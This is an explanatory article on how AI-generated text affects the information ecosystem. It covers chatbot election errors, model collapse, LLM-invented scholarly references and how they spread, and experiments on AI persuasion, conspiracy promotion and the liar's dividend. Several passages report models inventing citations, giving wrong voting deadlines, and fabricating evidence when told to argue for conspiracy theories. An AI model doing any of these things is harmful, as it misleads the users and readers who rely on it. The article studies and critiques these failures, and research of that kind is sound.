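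Many of these errors were harmless. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, reports that 5.9% of answers contained an error that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. Error rates varied more by chatbot than by question. Claude's answers were wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. In one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

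Error rates depend heavily on what testers count. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. This measure counts a long answer with one slip the same as a wholly wrong one. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported a more encouraging result, with chatbots correctly debunking false stories about three quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher whose students did as well with a search engine would be delighted. Comparing chatbots with people using search engines is the right kind of comparison, but most chatbot tests omit it.

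### Do models get worse by learning from machine text?

Developers train new models largely on crawled web pages, so the AI text on those pages becomes training data for later models. This raises the worry that models trained on the output of earlier models will degrade, a problem called model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) popularized the idea in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a chain of models, each mainly on text from the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and later models in the chain wrote nonsense.

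Rare material is lost through sampling. Suppose one page in 1,000 mentions some fact, and a model that has learned this rate exactly writes 1,000 new pages. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. In that case, a later model trained only on those pages cannot learn the fact.

Later work suggests that model collapse can be avoided. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the original human text and added each generation's output to it, and their models did not collapse. In the example, the page that mentions the fact stays in the training data but makes up a smaller share of it. The real web is somewhere between the two experiments, since many old pages survive while new ones are increasingly machine-written.

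Dolezal and colleagues argue that a 35% share of AI text among new pages makes model collapse a practical risk rather than a theoretical one, at least for pretraining. They expect less trouble in the later stages of training, which mostly use freshly made data. They leave open whether text from many different models does the same damage as a model's own output. So far, leading models have kept improving as the web's share of AI text has grown, which is evidence against a rapid collapse. But developers filter their training data, so this does not show that the raw web is harmless. A slow decline would be harder to notice. It would begin with facts that few pages mention, which already account for many of the models' mistakes.

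## How do invented references enter the scholarly record and stay there?

An invented reference usually enters the scholarly record because an author takes it from an LLM without looking it up, and the moderators, reviewers and editors who handle the paper don't look it up either. It stays because search engines list it and other authors copy it.

One such reference is to an article called "Education governance and datafication". Williamson (2026), in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, describes finding it in December 2025 in a manuscript submitted to a journal he edits. The manuscript named him as the author and placed the article in volume 20 of the *European Educational Research Journal*. Williamson has published in that journal and works on the topics in the title, but he never wrote the article. When he searched the web, he found the same title attributed to him and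 Nelli Piattoeva, a real co-author of his, with a different journal and date, but that article does not exist either.

### From the chatbot to the manuscript

Nobody has shown where this reference came from, but like most LLM inventions it combines real pieces. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a study of the reference, which found that such combinations are predictable. Two authors who ask a chatbot about the same subject may therefore get nearly the same invented article without copying from each other.

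Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had several AI models write references from memory on 50 computing topics. Every model got the authors' names wrong more often than any other detail. A writer who knows the field may notice an unlikely set of names, but a newcomer has little basis for doubting them.

Authors who check their references can still miss an invented one. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) describe how Google Scholar alerted Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who looks for fabricated papers, that a dental journal had cited him. He did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of one of his preprints, but it gave *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI (a permanent identifier) did not lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper said that ChatGPT had suggested possible references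 and that the team had verified them all, but that this corrupted one had slipped in during drafting. The journal corrected the reference in March 2026.

### Past moderators and reviewers

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many invented references enter the scholarly record. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives. Three hold mainly preprints: arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds peer-reviewed biomedical papers. A program searched for each cited title in two large databases. An LLM then removed references to non-academic sources, and the team looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

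Some real titles fail to match because they contain typing errors or odd formatting, or because no database covers the work. The overall failure rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. The researchers treat the earlier rate as ordinary error and count only the excess as invented. For example, if 10 references in every 1,000 failed to match before ChatGPT and 14 do now, they would estimate that 4 in 1,000 are invented, but they couldn't identify which 4 of the 14.

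By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. Extending the trend to December gives an estimated 146,932 invented references in the four archives for 2025. The failure rate was higher in the arXiv subfields and papers whose abstracts had more of the wording typical of LLMs. Researchers citing more obscure sources could also have raised the rate, but that would not obviously explain this pattern.

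Moderators at arXiv screen manuscripts before posting them. One study examined 30,981 manuscripts they had rejected and found that, by August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in these were invented, several times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Even so, 78.8% of invented references passed moderation. Moderators do not audit reference lists, so they presumably stopped the rest mostly by rejecting manuscripts that were weak in other ways.

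Peer review removes few invented references. The researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Checking 50 references at two minutes each would take a reviewer 100 minutes, in addition to the time needed to read the paper.

The 85.3% figure covers only preprints that a journal went on to publish, so it leaves out any manuscript that an editor rejected over its references. Some evidence suggests that editors do this quite often. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, told Naddaf and Quill that in January 2026 she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions because of fake references. Grounded AI, a company that sells reference checks to publishers, said its tool flags roughly ten times as many suspect references in submissions as in published work. So journals may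 well be stopping most invented references by rejecting the papers that contain them, while rarely removing one from a paper they accept.

### Into Google Scholar and out again

Once a paper is online, Google Scholar reads its reference list and tries to link each entry to a document. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, explains that when Google Scholar finds no document, it may create a record from the reference alone and label it as a citation. The record has no abstract and usually no link, but it does have a title, authors and a count of the papers that cite it. This is useful for real works that exist only in print, but Google Scholar can create the same kind of record for an invented article.

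Tay, a librarian, found that Google Scholar listed 43 citations to a fake article, apparently the one attributed to Williamson and Piattoeva. He asked the free version of ChatGPT, which can search the web, to find it. The chatbot replied that the article existed, but its evidence was a page from another journal that had merely cited it. A paid version sometimes recognised the fake because it found a social media post in which the supposed authors had disowned the article. Han, Manoharan and colleagues also warn researchers in *When Citations Lead Nowhere* that a search engine may list a work only because other papers have mentioned it.

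Copying of this kind is much older than LLMs. Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017) reports that Pieter Kroonenberg, a statistician, searched for the article "The art of writing a scientific article" and found that neither it nor its journal existed, although other works had cited it almost 400 times. Harzing (2019), in *The phantom reference strikes again*, traced it to the publisher Elsevier, which had made it up to show authors how to format a reference. Some papers citing Williamson's phantom article are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so it too may have started with a human mistake. However, Tay notes that these papers are very poor sources and that their dates may be wrong.

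Zhao's count tends to miss the most widely cited invented references. At the last step, the team accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so an invented article with 43 citations would probably pass. The team did find a growing number of titles that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them.

Zhao and colleagues also worry that future models will learn invented references from the papers they train on, which would resemble model collapse on a small scale. Tay doubts this because any one false reference is a tiny part of the training text. A chatbot that searches the web can pick up a false reference without being trained on it.

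### Why two audits of biomedical papers disagree

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to *The Lancet*, reports an audit of 2.47 million PubMed Central papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. The audit identified 4,046 individual invented references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

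Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as the Lancet audit found in more than three years. Timing explains part of the difference, since there were few invented references in 2023, but the gap remains when both figures are for 2025. The Lancet audit found invented references in one paper in 458. Affected papers had 1.4 on average, and the team could check about 39 references per paper, so roughly one reference in 12,000 was invented. Zhao's rate is 0.27%, or one in 370, which is about thirty times as high.

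The biggest reason for the gap is probably that Topaz and colleagues had to leave out 23% of the references in their Lancet study. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two methods. Topaz and colleagues checked whether each reference's DOI or PubMed number led to the work named and, if it did not, searched for the title in four databases. They could do this only for references with an identifier, which were 97.1 million of 125.6 million. Invented references are likely to be common among the rest, since a work that does not exist has no identifier of its own. If nearly all invented references are in the excluded group, only about 1.2% of that group would have to be invented to bring the overall rate to 0.27% and close the gap.

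The Lancet audit was also strict. A reference had to fail every test, and then an LLM and human checkers screened out false alarms. According to Practical Neurology, the team estimated how many of the references it flagged were fabricated, but not how many fabricated references it missed.

Zhao's figure may be somewhat too high for a different reason. Authors sometimes ask an LLM only to format their references, and the LLM also rewords a title. If the new wording differs too much from the original, the title will not match and adds to the excess, even though the cited work is real. The team says its matching tolerates small differences, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

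A third count suggests that the Lancet figure is well below the truth. For Naddaf and Quill's article, *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI ran more than 4,000 publications from 2025 through the company's tool, then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of those, 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. That is about one publication in 62, compared with the Lancet's one in 458, and the true rate could be higher because the reporters left a few hundred less suspicious publications unchecked. Their sample covers all subjects, so the comparison is rough. Still, the Lancet figure is best read as a minimum. Zhao's is a better guide to scale, though it doesn't identify individual offenders.

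### Audits of single fields

Smaller audits can check more by hand. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from three leading conferences in 2024 and 2025 in computational linguistics, a field that studies language models. A program flagged 2,950 papers with references whose titles matched nothing in the databases, and the researchers then searched for those works by hand. Only a tenth of the flagged papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025, contained an invented reference. More than half of the 2025 cases came from the last conference of the year. Badalova and Mayr report that the problem continued in 2026, when final checks at one of the conferences found references to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers.

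In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) started with 113,588 references from computing education papers published since 2021. They narrowed these to 464 candidates and confirmed that 30 were invented. Those 30 appeared in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. At the field's main American conference, the number of invented references rose from 3 to 17 in a year. Most of the references that first looked suspicious were not invented, often because the publisher's database had garbled a correct entry. Of the 30 invented references, 17 attached false authors to a real title. Zhao's method, which checks only titles, would count those as genuine.

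Han and colleagues looked at more than 3,200 papers on AI in education and related subjects and found 69 with at least one reference they could not verify. They note that a reference may be unverifiable for ordinary reasons, such as missing details.

| Audit | Papers | Share with at least one such reference |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical, 2025 | 0.2% |
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical, early 2026 | 0.4% |
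| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, all subjects, 2025 | 1.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Computational linguistics, 2024 | 0.3% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Computational linguistics, 2025 | 2.6% |
| Denny and colleagues | Main computing education conference, 2026 | 2.3% |
| Han and colleagues | AI in education and related fields, 2023–2025 | 2.2% |

### Who makes the errors, and who gets the credit

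Inexperienced authors produce more invented references. Zhao and colleagues compared papers that probably contain invented references with others from the same field and month. On arXiv, the first group's last-named authors had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than the second group's. The gap was 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of invented references, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list before submission.

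By 2025 these authors had largely caught up in output. The researchers suggest that LLMs let inexperienced or careless authors produce many more papers and, with them, more errors. That may be right, although people who had published little before 2023 were mostly early in their careers and would have published faster anyway.

Even journal editors have published work with invented references. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* describes an editorial that credited real scholars with papers they say they never wrote. At least nine of its 31 references were to non-existent articles or had the wrong journal or authors, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*.

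Invented references disproportionately credit researchers who are already prominent. Many of the authors they name match no real researcher, but those who do have 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors in comparable real references, and are slightly more likely to have male names. One would expect this pattern from a program that reproduces the names most common in its training data.

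A few stray citations do little for anyone's career, so the direct effect is small. Zhao and colleagues suspect a larger indirect effect, because the real references in the same papers also favour prominent authors. If LLMs recommend famous researchers whenever someone asks for sources, they could shift credit across the whole literature even without inventing references. The evidence for this is weaker, because the comparison papers were matched on field, date and length of reference list but not on the authors' experience, and newcomers may cite famous work more often whether or not they use a chatbot.

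### Two cases from 2025

*Forty years of fertility transition in Hong Kong* (Bai, Yip and colleagues, 2025), a study of falling birth rates, appeared in *China Population and Development Studies*. The journal received it in March and accepted it in September, a day after the final revision. At least 20 of its 61 references appeared not to exist, according to The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025). In an apology reported in VnExpress' *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found*, Paul Yip, the professor responsible for the paper, said the lead author, a doctoral student, had used AI to help with the references and had not verified them. Yip said he learned of the problem only when people raised it online.

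The journal at first defended the paper. RTHK's *HKU confirms fake AI citations in research paper* (2025) describes how the case ended in December. The University of Hong Kong found that the student had not disclosed the AI-generated references. The journal retracted the paper at Yip's request, and Yip stepped down as associate dean. The student faced disciplinary proceedings, and the university promised stronger compulsory training for all its researchers. The paper had six authors and spent six months with the journal, but a third of its references went unchecked.

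In the other case, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a ten-year plan for its schools, colleges and universities in August 2025. Two education professors had led the work, which took 18 months. The 418-page plan cited at least 15 sources that do not exist. One was a film called *Schoolyard Games*, supposedly made by Canada's National Film Board, according to a CBC report quoted in Price's *Canada* (2025). Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025) notes that the plan also recommended teaching students and educators about AI, including its ethics.

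VOCM (2025) reported that the education minister, Bernard Davis, denied that AI had played any part, telling reporters "Absolutely not". After a change of government, his old department said AI had generated the false references. The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* reports that the two professors did not know where the errors came from and could "only assume that it happened with government". The province took the report off its website and hired a firm to check every reference.

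In Hong Kong, the paper had a responsible author, the journal could retract it and the university could investigate. Many people had handled the Canadian report, but there was no comparable procedure, and months later nobody had publicly established who put the references in. Davis also said that the false references had not affected the recommendations, which would mean that they had done little to support them.

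### How much does it matter?

These rates are low in most collections. In PubMed Central, 0.27% means that one reference in 370 is invented, and even on SSRN the figure is 2 in 100. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that 91% of the affected papers in the Lancet audit had only one or two invented references, unlike the paper from Hong Kong. Topaz considers many of these honest mistakes, and thinks a correction is enough when the reference is incidental to the findings. The dental paper that miscited Cabanac is a good example, since its co-author says the error did not affect the conclusions.

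Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argue in a commentary on the Lancet audit that journals should retract any paper with an invented reference, because authors are responsible for all of its content and would then check more carefully. David Resnik, a specialist in research integrity, thinks the decision should depend on the reference's role in the paper. Resnik's rule seems better for judging findings, but invented references can still be serious under it, because in a review article the references are the data. The audit found invented references at a 57% higher rate in reviews than in other papers. Doctors and policymakers often rely on reviews because they have no time to read the original studies.

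Even an incidental invented reference can make a reader doubt the rest of a paper, as the student's tutor did. But by February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers in the Lancet audit, so most readers would have had no warning.

Citing real sources for claims they do not support may be a more serious problem than inventing references. Zhao and colleagues say it is more common, though they give no rate. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics, told Retraction Watch that invented references are the "tip of the iceberg". A title search will not catch a misused source, because someone has to read the source to notice the misuse. Researchers misrepresented each other's work long before LLMs, and without rates from before and after their arrival, it is hard to say how much worse the problem has become.

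Better tools could reduce the number of invented references. Tay describes how some academic search assistants avoid inventing them. These assistants retrieve passages from a curated database, and each passage has a code. The LLM cites passages only by their codes, and an ordinary program checks that each code belongs to a passage in the database, then replaces it with the stored reference. The LLM never writes an author or a title, so it has almost no chance to make one up. It can still attach a real reference to a claim that the passage does not make, and a reader who looks up the reference will find that it exists.

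### Checks and penalties

Topaz and colleagues want publishers to check references automatically before peer review. Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references, of which 33 were invented or otherwise faulty. RefChecker, the most sensitive tool, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker wrongly flagged 20 sound references but missed 15 faulty ones.

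False alarms matter even more in a journal, where nearly all references are real. At the PubMed Central rate, 10,000 references would include 27 invented ones. If RefChecker performed as it did in the test, it would catch about 26 of them and wrongly flag about 5,000 real references. The test covered only three documents, and cleaner reference lists should produce far fewer false alarms. Still, a flag from such a tool is a reason to look up the reference but too weak a basis for rejecting the paper.

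Editors can save effort by starting with papers that have several flagged references. In Sakai and colleagues' audit, about three quarters of papers with four or more flagged references contained an invented one, compared with one in twenty of those with a single flagged reference. But two thirds of the affected papers had only one or two, so editors who checked only papers with several would miss most of them.

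Penalties for submitting invented references vary widely. Naddaf and Quill report that Springer Nature withdraws submissions that contain them, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors look minor. Johnston's journal does not let authors resubmit the work. Denny and colleagues report that arXiv has proposed long bans for authors who submit fabricated references. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* says arXiv has introduced its first sanctions.

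A ban gives authors a strong reason to spend two minutes on a search. But Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties, because an author may have copied the reference in good faith from a contaminated database. They found a non-existent paper that Google Scholar lists and other papers cite. An author who copied that entry was careless but may never have used an LLM. That is a good reason for a person to review each case and to be more lenient about a single copied error, though it would not excuse 20 false references out of 61.

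Journals have relied more on general rules about AI. Most publishers require authors to disclose their use of it, although the details differ. Zhao and colleagues cite a *PNAS* paper by He and Bu (2026) titled *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*. More AI-assisted writing does not necessarily mean more invented references, since an author can use an LLM for every sentence and still look up every source. But disclosure rules do not require authors to check their sources. Even if the student in Hong Kong had declared the use of AI, the editors would still have had to search for 61 titles.

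## Does AI-generated text make people believe false things, or doubt true ones?

In experiments, AI-generated text can do both. People who discuss a false claim with a chatbot that argues for it often come to believe it, and on average the shift is about as large as when the chatbot argues against it. People who learn how hard AI fakes are to spot trust real news slightly less. But the researchers made sure that participants paid attention, and it is much less clear how often either effect occurs outside experiments.

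### Persuasion, and how much of it is false

The largest set of tests comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 LLMs instructed to persuade them of a particular position. They rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, the conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Talking to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and about 40% of the effect remained a month later.

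A tax or housing policy is neither true nor false, so changing someone's mind about one does not in itself give them a false belief, but inaccurate evidence from the models could. The researchers had another LLM check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations against the web, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Models were more persuasive when they made more claims, and the changes that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive versions made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across the study. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. At two minutes per claim, checking all 22 would take about 44 minutes, while the conversations in the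 study lasted nine minutes on average.

The models' persuasiveness does not seem to have come from their false claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. This is only partly reassuring, since participants did not penalise false claims, presumably because they could not tell which ones were false.

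*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later study, compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

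The AI systems seem to have won because they wrote faster. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and pace, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them. So its advantage came from producing apparent evidence much faster than anyone could examine it, the same imbalance that has weakened fluent prose as a sign of quality.

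### Wrong answers that come with reasons

Most people who get a false statement from a chatbot have asked it a question and received a wrong answer with a plausible reason, rather than talked to a chatbot set up to persuade them. The experiment closest to this situation is *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,192 Americans each saw 20 news headlines or trivia statements and rated how true each one seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. An AI system then labelled each statement true or false, wrongly about half the time, and participants could revise their ratings. Some saw only "this is true" or "this is false", while others also saw a short explanation by GPT-3, now a very old model.

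A fact-checker's wrong verdict, given without an explanation, raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. With or without an explanation, wrong verdicts lowered belief in true headlines more than twice as much as they raised belief in false ones, yet most discussion of AI misinformation concentrates on belief in false claims.

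Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possible reason is that people's first guesses were more often right than wrong, so honest explanations mostly confirmed what they already thought and left less to change. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.

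Scoring well on a test of careful thinking did not protect people from deceptive explanations. Those who said they knew a lot about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline when a deceptive explanation came with it. People were less likely to believe a false headline if the explanation, even if true, would not have shown that the headline was true. The researchers had picked the best of the explanations that GPT-3 produced, so ordinary chatbot errors may be less convincing.

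The study mislabels one of its trivia items. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and gives, as an example of a deceptive explanation, that the box is painted bright orange. Flight recorders are in fact bright orange. The results for headlines do not depend on this item.

### Conspiracy theories, for and against

The same persuasive ability can correct false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about a fifth on average. The drop lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and that evidence would do little to change them. Unlike a leaflet, the chatbot could respond to the specific evidence each person gave.

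The result did not show whether the chatbot had succeeded because it was right. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A fact-check rated 91% of these theories false. Participants then talked to an LLM that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

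| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The right-hand column replicates the 2024 finding with several models, though the participants were undecided rather than convinced. The left-hand column is worrying because, except in the third row, the truth had no consistent advantage. With the first two versions of GPT-4o, people even rated the model's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted the theory.

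The cases for and against a theory changed beliefs in different ways, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory tended to persuade many people that it might have some truth to it, while arguing against it led a smaller number to drop it almost completely.

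False beliefs acquired this way were also easy to correct. After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the model had misled them and gave them a second conversation to correct its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its original level. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10%. But these people got the correction immediately, from the organisation that had deceived them, whereas someone who picks up a false belief from a chatbot at home has nobody to arrange a correction.

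When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments (third row of the table), its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two thirds. In 15% of those conversations, it didn't argue for the theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it. In the rest, it was still somewhat persuasive. It selected mostly true statements to suggest a false conclusion, which fact-checking each statement would not catch.

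A fourth frontier model in the study, GPT-5.2, usually argued against a theory when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. The prompt allowed all four models to invent evidence, but only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims in those conversations were false, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures show that a developer can build a capable model that resists such instructions, though they aren't a current ranking of the companies, because newer models have since come out.

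People were also more careful about what they would repeat than about what they believed. In the last experiment, they wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. When a model argued for the theory, the share willing to post in its favour rose by at most 9 points, which could have been due to chance. If people behave like this outside the experiment, fewer false beliefs will spread than we would expect from the changes in private belief. But no one posted anything, and people may say they are more cautious than they are.

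### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also do harm without fooling anyone. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, used the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that a person caught doing something wrong can get from the existence of convincing fakes. A genuine recording used to be strong evidence because few people could forge one. Once the public learns that forgery is easy, the person on the recording can say it is fake, and some people will believe this or at least become unsure. Chesney and Citron argued that the liar's dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about fakes, since warnings that help viewers resist forgeries also make false denials more believable.

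Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing real scandals as fake. In five experiments, more than 15,000 Americans read or watched reports of real political scandals. Some then saw a made-up response in which the politician called the story fake. In one version the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another the politician blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally round.

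Both versions of the claim worked against written reports. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* reports that the claim reduced opposition to the politician by 10 to 12 percentage points, to around a third of respondents. It helped politicians more than silence or an apology did, across party lines. The claim made little difference against video, although Chesney and Citron had been most worried about recordings. The experiments predate today's video generators, and Brookings warns that false claims of fakery may work better as people become more aware of what AI can do.

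The experiments show that politicians can keep support by calling a scandal fake, at least when the reports are written, but it is less clear that AI had much to do with this. Calling the story fake worked at least as well as simply denying it, but politicians could deny stories long before LLMs existed. The claim didn't consistently make people less likely to believe in the scandal, and it did not reduce their trust in the media. Some people may have kept supporting the politician while thinking the story was true. The experiments don't establish that LLMs make the claim more effective, which would require comparing people who know about AI text with people who don't.

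Written evidence may always have been vulnerable, since anyone in 1990 could type a false memo or invent a quotation, and readers had to rely on whoever published it. LLMs greatly reduce the work of forging something long and detailed, such as a year of plausible emails. That should make "somebody generated that" a more believable excuse, though no experiment described here has tested this directly.

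### Warnings about AI, and what readers do next

*Echoes of Doubt* (2025) reports an online experiment in which information about generative AI made news less believable. The study distinguishes between people's ability to tell true news from false and their general tendency to think that online news is false. The distinction matters because a warning can increase that tendency without improving people's ability to tell the difference.

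In an invented example, a reader believes 80% of true articles and 30% of false ones before a warning, and 70% and 20% after it. The gap is still 50 percentage points, so she is no better at telling them apart. If 950 of every 1,000 articles she sees are true, she now rejects 95 more true articles and only 5 more false ones. A warning like this only makes sense if false articles are much more common than 50 in 1,000, or if believing a false article does far more harm than rejecting a true one.

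The other study measured behaviour as well as attitudes. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, worked with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large and respected German newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 of its readers took one of two quizzes, assigned at random. One group tried to say which pictures in three pairs were AI-generated. The other saw real pictures and had to say where they were taken. The first group got 28% of answers right and the second got 88%.

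The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations, a clear but moderate change. It also very slightly reduced trust in every outlet the researchers asked about, from public broadcasters to TikTok, including the newspaper itself. In later results from the same experiment, reported in Campante, Durante and colleagues' 2026 slides, also titled *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, trust in the newspaper fell by about 0.02 points from an average of 2.9 on a 0-to-3 scale.

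The readers who trusted the newspaper slightly less went on to visit its website more often. Their daily visits rose by 2.5% relative to the other group in the first three days, though the difference faded over the following weeks. After five months, roughly 3% of them had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with 4% of the other group, which is about a third fewer cancellations.

Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which readers want accurate information and AI makes every source less reliable. If a careful newspaper can limit the damage, its lead over other sources grows even as its own reliability falls. On an invented scale, the newspaper's reliability might drop from 90 to 85 while a social media feed's drops from 60 to 40. A reader would then be right to trust both less but spend more time with the newspaper.

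This is encouraging, but mainly for newspapers that people already trust. About 94% of the participants were subscribers, and nearly half were over 60. Among the lightest readers of the site, visits did not increase. The quiz used pictures instead of text, and it came from the newspaper, so some readers may have stayed because they appreciated the help. A survey of 1,683 people in February 2026, using a different sample, found no detectable effect on trust or concern. One quiz did not appear to make anyone permanently suspicious, but years of headlines about AI fakes might, and this experiment can't show whether they would.

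### The sceptical case

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. They consider the worries that AI will increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality and tailor it to individuals. On quantity, they argue that supply was never what limited misinformation, since additional false articles still need readers. Most people see little misinformation because they mostly follow mainstream sources and pay limited attention to politics. The minority who seek it out already have more than they can read.

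They also doubt that better quality or tailoring would make much difference. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* summarises their argument that polished content can conflict with other aims, such as seeming authentic, and that tailored messages do little if people never pay attention to them.

Later studies of tailoring and the record of recent elections both support the sceptics. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study tried three ways of giving models personal information about the people they were talking to, and the average gain in persuasion was 0.43 points out of 100. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) looked back at the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects people had predicted from AI did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more.

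Their argument looks weaker on quality. Two years after their paper, it was clear that an LLM in conversation could shift opinion more than a written message could, and by 2026 AI systems were beating champion debaters. But these systems can only persuade people who engage with them. If one voter in a hundred has a conversation that moves her by 9.4 points, the average voter moves by less than 0.1 points, and after a month by less than 0.04. Attention is perhaps the most important limit, according to the 2025 persuasion study, because it is unclear how many people would choose to have a long, fact-heavy argument about politics with a machine.

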